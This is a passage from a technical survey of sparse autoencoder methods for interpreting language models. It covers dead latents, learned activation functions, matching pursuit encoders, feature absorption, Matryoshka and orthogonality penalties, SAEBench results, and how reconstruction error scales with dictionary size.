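Later comparisons suggest that the large gain came from replacing ReLU and that the choice of replacement matters less. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) measured published autoencoders for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents each. The ReLU autoencoder had a squared error of 0.026 and added 0.40 nats of loss, with 122 active latents. JumpReLU and TopK, with 155 and 160 active latents, both had an error of about 0.013 and added about 0.12 nats. The difference in the number of active latents explains only part of this gap, since a better activation function cut the ReLU autoencoder's error to 0.017 with 121 active latents. TopK had slightly less error than JumpReLU but added slightly more loss.

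### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error provides no gradient to update its weights. If its encoder direction drifts to where no input can activate it, it stays inactive. Researchers usually call a latent dead after about 10 million tokens without activity. The problem worsens as the dictionary grows, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they used no countermeasures. Dead latents waste computation and make the working dictionary smaller than its nominal size.

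Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by periodically giving dead latents new starting weights. Gao and colleagues relied on two other measures. They started each encoder direction parallel to the latent's atom, so that every latent at first responds to the direction it writes, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. AuxK works as follows:

1. Compute the residual error, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the dead latents only, take those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512.
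3. Decode these latents into an estimate ê of the residual error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖², with a weight of about 1/32, to the training loss.

AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, until some are useful enough to be selected normally. It adds about 10% to the computation needed for training. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4.

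Dead latents are still common in published dictionaries. In Yin and colleagues' tests, one TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M had 4,096 latents and a budget of 640 active latents per token, but 77% of its latents never activated on the evaluation text. That left about 940 in use, only about 170 more than the activation's 768 dimensions. A comparison of two designs with the same nominal dictionary size can be quite unequal if one has many more dead latents.

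### Learned and signed activation functions

ReLU and its successors have fixed shapes, apart from their thresholds. Yin and colleagues, in work first released in June 2026, let training choose the shape. Their encoder passes each pre-activation h through a ratio of two polynomials and sets negative results to zero:

z = C_out · max(0, P(h/C_in) / Q(h/C_in))

The numerator P has degree 9 and the denominator Q has degree 8. Q never falls below 1, so division by zero can't occur. All latents share the same curve, so it adds only 20 numbers to the autoencoder. Yin and colleagues started from published autoencoders, set the curve to approximate their existing activation function, and then trained everything a little further while holding L0 almost constant.

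| Model | Starting design | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Added loss, before and after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ReLU | 51 | 3.0% | 0.142 → 0.101 |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 32 | 9.3% | 0.114 → 0.096 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 501 | 75.4% | 0.114 → 0.018 |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 314 | 5.0% | 0.036 → 0.035 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 640 | 13.3% | 0.010 → 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 1,272 | 69.2% | 0.031 → 0.016 |
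| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 712 | 0.9% | 0.016 → 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 640 | 4.9% | 0.031 → 0.031 |

The gains on ReLU come mainly from training the curve, not from the extra training alone. In a control on Pythia with about 122 active latents, further training lowered the error from 0.0260 to 0.0254 with the curve frozen and to 0.0169 with the curve trainable. The learned curve developed a smooth jump near zero, roughly like the one JumpReLU has by design.

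The largest percentage improvements in the table come from codes with hundreds of active latents, too many for most interpretability work. On Pythia, with 4,096 latents, the improvement over TopK was 13% at an L0 of 640 but only 0.6% at about 20. At low L0, a freely learned curve is hardly better than a threshold, so changing the shape of the activation function may bring little further improvement.

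Latents in a standard sparse autoencoder also cannot be negative. If a network uses one direction for a quantity that varies both ways, such as pressure that is too high or too low, the dictionary needs two opposite atoms to represent it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) uses the same atom for both signs and gives each latent a gate with two thresholds. The latent is positive when the gate's pre-activation is above δ⁺, negative when it is below −δ⁻, and zero in between.

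In principle, such a dictionary could be as small as half the usual size. Wieciech and colleagues therefore compared a sign-aware autoencoder with 16,384 latents to ordinary Gated autoencoders with 32,768 and 16,384 latents, at an L0 of 64. The table shows the sign-aware score minus the Gated score, in percentage points.

| Model | Site | Explained variance, against 32,768 | Explained variance, against 16,384 | Dead latents, against 32,768 |
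|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | MLP output | +1.6 | +1.7 | −73.5 |
| Pythia-1B | Attention output | −0.8 | −0.8 | −34.9 |
| Pythia-1B | Residual stream | +0.05 | +0.01 | −54.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MLP output | +2.2 | +1.3 | −82.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Attention output | −0.7 | −0.6 | −62.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Residual stream | −0.1 | −0.2 | −41.3 |

The sign-aware dictionary matched a Gated dictionary twice its size, but most of the larger dictionary's latents were dead. On SmolLM3's MLP output, 83% of the Gated latents were dead at an L0 of 77, which left about 5,600 working, while nearly all 16,384 sign-aware latents were alive. Wieciech and colleagues attribute the gains on MLP outputs to the signs, but some of the benefit may come from having more live latents.

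In a blinded test, a judge could also rarely name opposite meanings for a latent's two signs, so the pressure example is not typical. The design can be unstable too. With 32,768 latents, some runs on SmolLM3's residual stream reconstructed activations far worse than always predicting the mean would have. Starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this.

### The amortisation gap

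A standard encoder has to choose all its latents in one step, whatever its activation function. An iterative solver can choose some, compute what remains of the activation, and revise its choices. *Amortisation* means replacing a separate search for each activation with one trained function, in this case the encoder. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is both flexible enough to return the best code and trained well enough to do so.

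The three-atom dictionary from the worked example, with directions 120 degrees apart, shows how the encoder's limited flexibility causes errors. When features 1 and 2 were both active at strength 1, the encoder returned 0.5 for each. No other weights would give the correct latents for every input. Latent 1 should equal 1 for the inputs d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. If its pre-activation is w·x + b, these three values are equal only if w·d₂ and w·d₃ are both zero. Since d₂ and d₃ span the plane, w must then be zero, so latent 1 has the same pre-activation for every input, including those without feature 1.

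In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, even where a solver could. This gap could be small in practice, because the theorem requires the encoder to handle all sparse combinations of features, while an encoder for a real model only has to handle the combinations that occur in text.

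O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured it. With synthetic data that had 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, they scored each method by how well its latents correlated with the true feature strengths. An iterative solver scored over 10% higher than a standard autoencoder. They then trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 activations, each with a linear decoder and 16,896 latents:

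| Encoder | Unexplained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one linear map and ReLU | 6.1% | 35.7 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 5.5% | 31.1 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 7.0% | about 18.6 |

The hidden-layer encoder had less error with fewer active latents, so at least part of the gap is real in a language model. The solver's result is harder to judge because it used about half as many latents only after discounting a large number of tiny values, and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for this scale. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder might find features the network cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues found that descriptions of the hidden-layer encoder's latents predicted when they were active better than descriptions of the standard encoder's latents did, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6. The hidden-layer encoder's latents are therefore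 easier to describe, but this does not prove that GPT-2 uses them.

Matching pursuit is a simple solver that several groups have turned into an encoder. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder and repeats one step: find the atom with the largest dot product with the remainder, add that amount to its latent, and subtract the same amount of the atom from the remainder. For the two-feature input above, which has a squared length of 1, it proceeds as follows:

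| Step | Atom | Amount added | Code so far | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | d₂ | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.75, 0) | 0.19 |
| 3 | d₁ | 0.375 | (0.875, 0.75, 0) | 0.05 |
| 4 | d₂ | 0.19 | (0.875, 0.94, 0) | 0.01 |

The one-step encoder's error was 0.25. Matching pursuit reaches a lower error in two steps and gets steadily closer to the true code, (1, 1, 0), without activating a third latent.

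In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with this encoder on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, the matching pursuit autoencoder had less error than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at every sparsity level tested, despite having half as many parameters because it has no encoder weights. With 10 active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its atoms overlapped more than those of the other autoencoders across the whole dictionary, but the atoms selected for any one image overlapped less. A one-step encoder has trouble with similar atoms because they all respond to the same input, whereas matching pursuit subtracts the first atom's contribution before selecting the next.

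*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that users can run more steps after training without raising the error, whereas TopK autoencoders often get worse when k changes. The method is slower, however, because every step compares the remainder with the dictionary again. A better solver can also lower the error without finding the right features, as *SynthSAEBench* shows on synthetic data.

Solvers also let researchers compare dictionaries separately from their encoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the decoders of trained ReLU and Gated autoencoders and chose the latents for both with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. Replacing the encoder with the solver made less difference for Gated than for ReLU. With the solver, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary, though the ReLU dictionary came from a run with about 100 active latents,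 several times as many as the best Gated run. Most of the difference between the two designs therefore seems to come from how well their encoders choose latents rather than from the quality of their dictionaries.

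## How a linear decoder builds the reconstruction

A linear decoder can only return a weighted sum of atoms plus a bias, but researchers can change which atoms the autoencoder learns by constraining them or adding terms to the loss. Several of these changes raise the reconstruction error slightly, which researchers accept because the dictionary with the lowest error at a given sparsity often has misleading latents.

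### Atom length, bias and encoder weights

Most sparse autoencoders keep every atom at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the L1 penalty just by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the latents. Others let the lengths vary and penalise each latent's value times the length of its atom. TopK has no such penalty, but unit length is still convenient because each latent's value is then the length of the vector it adds.

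The bias b_dec supplies the part that all activations share, which is roughly their mean. Without it, at least one latent would have to be active on nearly every token to represent the mean, which would take up 5% of the active latents at an L0 of 20. TopK and several other designs also subtract b_dec from the activation before encoding, so that the encoder and decoder use the same centre.

The encoder can reuse the atoms as its own weights, as in the earlier three-atom example. This is called weight tying. It halves the number of weights but causes false positives when atoms overlap. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). For the activation x = d₁, a tied encoder computes 1 and 0.8, so latent 2 is active even though its feature is absent. An encoder with separate weights can use the directions (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). Each is perpendicular to the other latent's atom, so the encoder computes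 1 and 0. With more atoms than dimensions, an encoder can reduce this interference but not remove it.

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder weights to the decoder weights in 2023, but most later designs keep them separate. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports keeping them separate. It found that the more a latent's atom overlapped with another atom, the further the latent's encoder direction was from its own atom. However, a separate encoder may have more parameters than it needs. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the trained encoder matched the transposed decoder multiplied by a single matrix shared by all latents. For a dictionary of 65,536 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, this matrix would have 5.3 million entries, while a separate encoder has 151 million weights.

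### Atoms built from real activations

An atom of length 1 can still point anywhere, including in directions that the model's activations never take. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. Such atoms lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every activation. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.3, 0.7) would be a permitted atom but (1, −1) would not. With one atom per row, the dictionary is

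D = WC + Λ.

C contains the reference activations, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Λ is zero in the strict version, and in the relaxed version it is a learned deviation whose size has a fixed upper limit. The training data contained hundreds of millions of activations, too many to use as references, so Fel and colleagues grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres.

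Researchers who wanted dictionaries that come out the same each time tested each design by training it from several random seeds. They matched the atoms of the resulting dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). On the vision model DINOv2, TopK scored 0.54 and the relaxed archetypal version scored 0.93. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.5% and 89.3% respectively.

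Part of this stability may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each atom starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share the centres start from the same dictionary. This makes their test with known answers important. They made collages of four objects each and checked how well a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 81% for TopK. All these experiments used vision models, so it is unclear how much language models would benefit.

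### Splitting the dictionary between experts

Most of the cost of training a large dictionary is in the encoder. The decoder can skip inactive latents, but the encoder has to compute every pre-activation before it knows which latents are inactive. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided most of this work by dividing the dictionary among N small TopK autoencoders, called experts, and using only one for each activation:

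1. A router, which is a small linear layer, computes a probability pᵢ for each expert.
2. The expert with the highest probability encodes and decodes x − b, where b is a shared bias.
3. The output is x̂ = pᵢEᵢ(x − b) + b, where Eᵢ is the chosen expert.

Multiplying by pᵢ lets the reconstruction error train the router. An extra loss term encourages the router to send the same number of activations to each expert.

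Mudide and colleagues compared Switch autoencoders with TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. With equal computation per activation, the Switch autoencoder had less reconstruction error, and each of its experts was as large as the whole TopK dictionary, at 24,576 atoms. With equal total dictionary size, it had more error than TopK but usually less than the ReLU and Gated autoencoders, while using up to 128 times less computation per activation. Switch autoencoders often needed about a tenth of TopK's training compute to reach a given error.

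The extra error at equal size seems to come from duplicated atoms. Only one expert handles each activation, so experts that use the same feature must each learn a copy of it. In the equal-size Switch dictionaries, 5% to 10% of atoms had a near-copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while the TopK dictionary had practically none. Switch autoencoders also did worse on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream.

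### Splitting and absorption

More efficient training makes larger dictionaries possible. These add some new features, but they also split a smaller dictionary's features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when dictionary size doubled, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts.

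Splitting is sometimes harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L", both easy to understand. They also found a worse form, feature absorption, in which the general latent remains but fails to activate on an arbitrary set of tokens that it should cover.

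The main example comes from a published dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, and someone who looked at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably label it "starts with S". Yet it is inactive on the token "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 also supplies the information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that represents "starts with S" in the model's activations. The atom of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent typically is on S words, so it added about as much of the S direction as the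 main latent typically does. Deleting latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. After they removed the S direction from its atom, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is f₁ for other S words and f₁ + f₂ for "short". Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations perfectly:

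| | Separate atoms: f₁ and f₂ | Absorbing atoms: f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for other S words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The absorbing dictionary is sparser by both measures, and the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error. Under TopK, absorption also frees one of the k active latents allowed for "short", so another latent can be used to reduce the error. When one dictionary has lower error than another at the same L0, some of the difference may therefore come from absorption.

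A gradual path leads from one dictionary to the other. Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily along such a path while the error stays at zero. Their proof lets the absorbing atom grow longer, which lowers the penalty on its own. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, showed that the result holds with unit-length atoms too. If the second latent has taken over a fraction δ of f₁, the penalty on "short" is

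λ[(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)],

which falls from 2λ at δ = 0 to 1.41λ at δ = 1.

Absorption requires an encoder that turns the general latent off for "short". The encoder direction f₁ − f₂ does this, since its dot product is 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₁ + f₂. A tied ReLU encoder would use f₁, which gives 1 in both cases. Separate encoder weights reduce interference, but they also make absorption easier.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 absorbed feature 0. Absorption was partial when the data were less regular. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, its latent was usually still active alongside feature 1, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. When feature 0 was absent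 from 5% of feature 1's occurrences, the latent for feature 0 had a value of 0.67 when both features were present.

They then measured absorption in real models, using first letters because the correct answer is known for every token. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which the main first-letter latents were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent, with an atom partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, since the test excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents.

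A sparsity penalty can also favour the general latent at the expense of the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for this opposite case, in which one shared atom for fruit replaces those for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k specific features are active, each with a part of its own of size α. A single shared latent leaves an error of kα² and costs λ, while separate latents leave no error and cost kλ. The shared latent is cheaper when

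λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and required the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. Their largest dictionaries had 65,536 atoms, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each had to reconstruct the activation too, as did the full set. The loss adds up the errors:

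L = Σ_m ‖x − (b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m)‖²

The loss sums over the five sizes m and adds the usual term for dead latents. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

In the S example, suppose the smallest part of the dictionary includes the general latent, for f₁, but not the one for "short". With separate atoms, this part reconstructs "short" as f₁, which leaves a squared error of 1. With absorbing atoms, the general latent is inactive, and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every nested size that includes the general latent without the "short" latent, while it reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ. If the smallest part includes both latents, nesting does not protect against absorption.

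On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It used one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. At higher L0, inserting either design's reconstructions into the model increased the loss by about the same amount, despite the difference in explained variance. The Matryoshka autoencoder took about 50% longer to train.

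Nesting requires a small group of latents to reconstruct everything on its own, which encourages the group to merge features that often occur together. This problem is known as feature hedging. In the S example, the general latent would have less error on its own if its atom leaned slightly towards f₂. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run.

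### Penalties on overlapping atoms

In the S example, the separate atoms are perpendicular, but the absorbing atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71. To discourage such overlap, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to a BatchTopK autoencoder in *OrtSAE*. For each atom, they find the most similar other atom and square the cosine similarity; the penalty is the average of these squares. Comparing all pairs would be slow, so at each training step they divide the atoms at random into groups of 8,192 and compare only within groups. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a simpler penalty, the sum of squared dot products over all pairs, but the computation required grows with the square of the dictionary size.

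Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs with 65,536 atoms and about 70 active latents, at layer 20 of two models:

| Design | Explained variance, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption rate, Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance, Llama-3-8B | Absorption rate, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.4% | 0.371 | 70.4% | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.220 | 76.9% | 0.148 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.095 | 76.2% | 0.070 |
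| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.015 | 72.2% | 0.022 |

OrtSAE removes more than half of BatchTopK's absorption and lowers explained variance by 0.7 points. Matryoshka removes nearly all of it but lowers explained variance by 3 to 5 points. ReLU has the most error and the most absorption, so less error does not always mean more absorption.

An overlap penalty assumes that the network's features are nearly perpendicular. If two real features point in similar directions, the penalty pushes at least one atom away from its correct direction. The archetypal dictionaries had more overlap between atoms than TopK's but recovered known objects better.

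Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, published in June 2026, penalises similar atoms only through the latents that use them. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar atom. It then takes the values of both latents over a whole batch of tokens and computes

√(sum of squares of latent 1) + √(sum of squares of latent 2),

weighted by the squared cosine similarity of the two atoms. Take a batch with nine other S words and one "short". The L1 penalty prefers absorption, with a total of 10.4 against 11 for separate latents. The batch sum is 4.4 for absorption and 4.2 for separate latents, so the preference reverses even before the weighting, which reduces the penalty on perpendicular atoms to zero.

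The reversal depends on the general feature usually occurring without the specific one. If nine of the ten S words were "short", the unweighted sum would favour absorption again. Jin and colleagues checked a similar condition on 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained dictionaries, and it held for 88%. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

### What SAEBench found

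If designs with less error can have worse latents, researchers need other ways to compare them. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench for this purpose, with eight tests:

| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction into the model and measure the loss |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
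| Sparse probing | Classify texts, for example by language or sentiment, from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | Look for first-letter latents with exceptions |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing related facts |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete latents to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse |
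| Unlearning | Suppress latents to remove knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge |

One study compared over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The designs developed for better reconstruction scored similarly on some of the other tests. Sparse probing scores, for example, fell within a narrow range across designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Where designs did differ, the ones with lower reconstruction error didn't always do better. Gated autoencoders recovered more loss than a design called p-annealing but had more feature absorption.

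Matryoshka was the clear exception. On Gemma, it recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK but led on five of the eight tests (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200. As the dictionary grew, absorption worsened noticeably in every other design but only slightly in Matryoshka, and Matryoshka's SCR score generally improved while most others fell. Above an L0 of 200, however, Matryoshka was often no better than the others, and it did not lead on SCR on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

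In May 2026, Chanin found that SCR and TPP, two of the tests on which Matryoshka scored best, are unreliable. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell during training, which would mean that autoencoders get worse as they learn. On synthetic data with known features, better autoencoders got lower SCR scores when many latents were deleted. Chanin advises against using either test.

The most reliable test in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It distinguished BatchTopK from Matryoshka well, but was less effective at distinguishing variants of the same design. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, and on several tests the best variant was different for each seed. None of the tests separated autoencoders as clearly as mean squared error. The audit did not cover the absorption test, which diagnoses one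 specific failure rather than overall quality. Matryoshka has a large advantage on that test, and Korznikov and colleagues also found this advantage in their own comparison on two models.

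## What linear decoders fail to reconstruct

Every autoencoder described so far leaves some reconstruction error. If this error consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Researchers have tested whether this is the case by tracking how the error falls as dictionaries grow, and by analysing the error itself.

### Error and dictionary size

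Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations, each until its error stopped falling, and fitted one formula to the results. With m latents, of which k are active on each token, the unexplained variance is

U = A·m^(−α) + B,

where A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k), α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k and B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term is a power law, so each doubling of the dictionary cuts it by the same percentage. The second term, B, is a floor that does not depend on dictionary size. The table shows what the formula implies.

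| Active latents (k) | Cut in first term per doubling | U at 131,072 latents | U at 16.8 million latents | Floor (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11% | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 14% | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| 512 | 18% | 27% | 19% | 16% |

With 32 active latents, the floor makes up almost half of the error at 131,072 latents and two-thirds at 16.8 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence. The number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of latents. Compute per token is roughly proportional to m, so doubling the number of latents about triples the training compute. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

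A second fit covered autoencoders trained to the lowest error that a given amount of compute allows. It gave U = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084), where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under this fit, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the largest runs behind the fit used about a hundred-thousandth of that compute.

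Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since an infinitely large dictionary would have no error. They added the constant because the formula fitted much better with it. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones improve so slowly that they look constant. To test this, they trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, like GPT-2's activations. The error fell as m^(−0.04), compared with about m^(−0.26) for GPT-2. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and over 30 million times as many for noise. The "irreducible" term may therefore be reducible in principle, but not with any dictionary small enough to train.

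### Scaling at other layers

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of it separately to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published autoencoders. Larger dictionaries reduced the error faster at some layers than at others. The activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they can vary locally) and curvature, together with two related measures, predicted this rate at held-out layers better than the layer's depth did.

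In real models these properties vary together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 synthetic datasets in which they could set each property independently. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. This suggests that part of the floor comes from concept manifolds, which are curved sets of activations along which one concept varies. A sum of a few straight atoms can only approximate a curve. The evidence from real models is more limited. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, which is too few to estimate a floor. At the six layers with enough sizes, the floors followed the predicted order.

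Manifolds could also change what a larger dictionary learns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature. If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent, and it is best to use m latents for the m most frequent features. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the error from the omitted features falls as m^(−a).

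A manifold can use more than one latent, with each one covering a short, nearly straight piece. If the loss on each feature falls as n^(−b) when it has n latents, and b is smaller than a, extra latents go mostly to common manifolds. The number of features found then grows only as m^((1+b)/(1+a)), where m is the dictionary size. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger finds only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many of the latents in a dictionary of 100 million that it found only 3 million features.

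Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave like this. The autoencoders they trained on points around a circle kept improving with more latents, up to dozens. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the improvement stopped early.

A larger dictionary may not perform better after training, even when theory favours it. He and colleagues compared dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B's attention outputs at equal L0 and found that those with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with about 16,000. At one early layer, the larger dictionary also explained unusually little variance. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries have more feature splitting and absorption.

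### Splitting the residual error in two

A floor in a fitted curve does not show what the remaining error consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined it directly, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the residual error, e = x − x̂, for each activation.
2. Find the matrix M and constant c for which Mx + c is closest to e on average. This prediction is the linear error.
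3. Subtract it from e. What remains is the nonlinear error.
4. Repeat for dictionaries of different sizes and values of L0.

The regressions were fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for higher L0. Shrinkage alone doesn't seem to explain why the error is linearly predictable. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the map only corrected for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

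The size of the error was even easier to predict. At an L0 of about 50, a linear function of x explained roughly 80% to 95% of the variance in ‖e‖² at most layers, though less at the first and last few. One would expect this if the error were a sum of missing features. Suppose two perpendicular features are each either absent or present, with strengths 3 and 2 when present. The squared length of their sum is 0, 4, 9 or 13. A linear function that adds 3 times the first strength and 2 times the second gives the same four numbers. The match is only approximate if strengths vary or features overlap.

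As the dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank at the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0, both on average and on individual tokens. At other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Increasing L0 also reduced it. The same tokens remained hard to reconstruct, and multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well.

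These trends suggest that the linear error contains many of the features that larger dictionaries learn. To test this, Engels and colleagues trained one new autoencoder on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 latents. The two errors were about equal in size.

| | Trained on linear error | Trained on nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 54% | 59% |
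| Interpretability of latents | about 5 points higher | about 5 points lower |

The differences are in the expected direction but small. Even on the linear error, the new autoencoder left more than half of the variance unexplained, so this error is far from consisting only of missing features. The two parts differed more clearly in the prediction of squared length, which worked notably better for the linear error.

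Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered some of the language model's lost performance, roughly in proportion to the size of that part. At least some of the nonlinear error therefore affects what later layers compute.

### What "nonlinear" means in this test

The nonlinear error is the part of e that no linear function of x can predict. The autoencoder is itself a nonlinear function of x and introduces nonlinear error of its own, so the failure of linear prediction doesn't show that the network stores this part nonlinearly.

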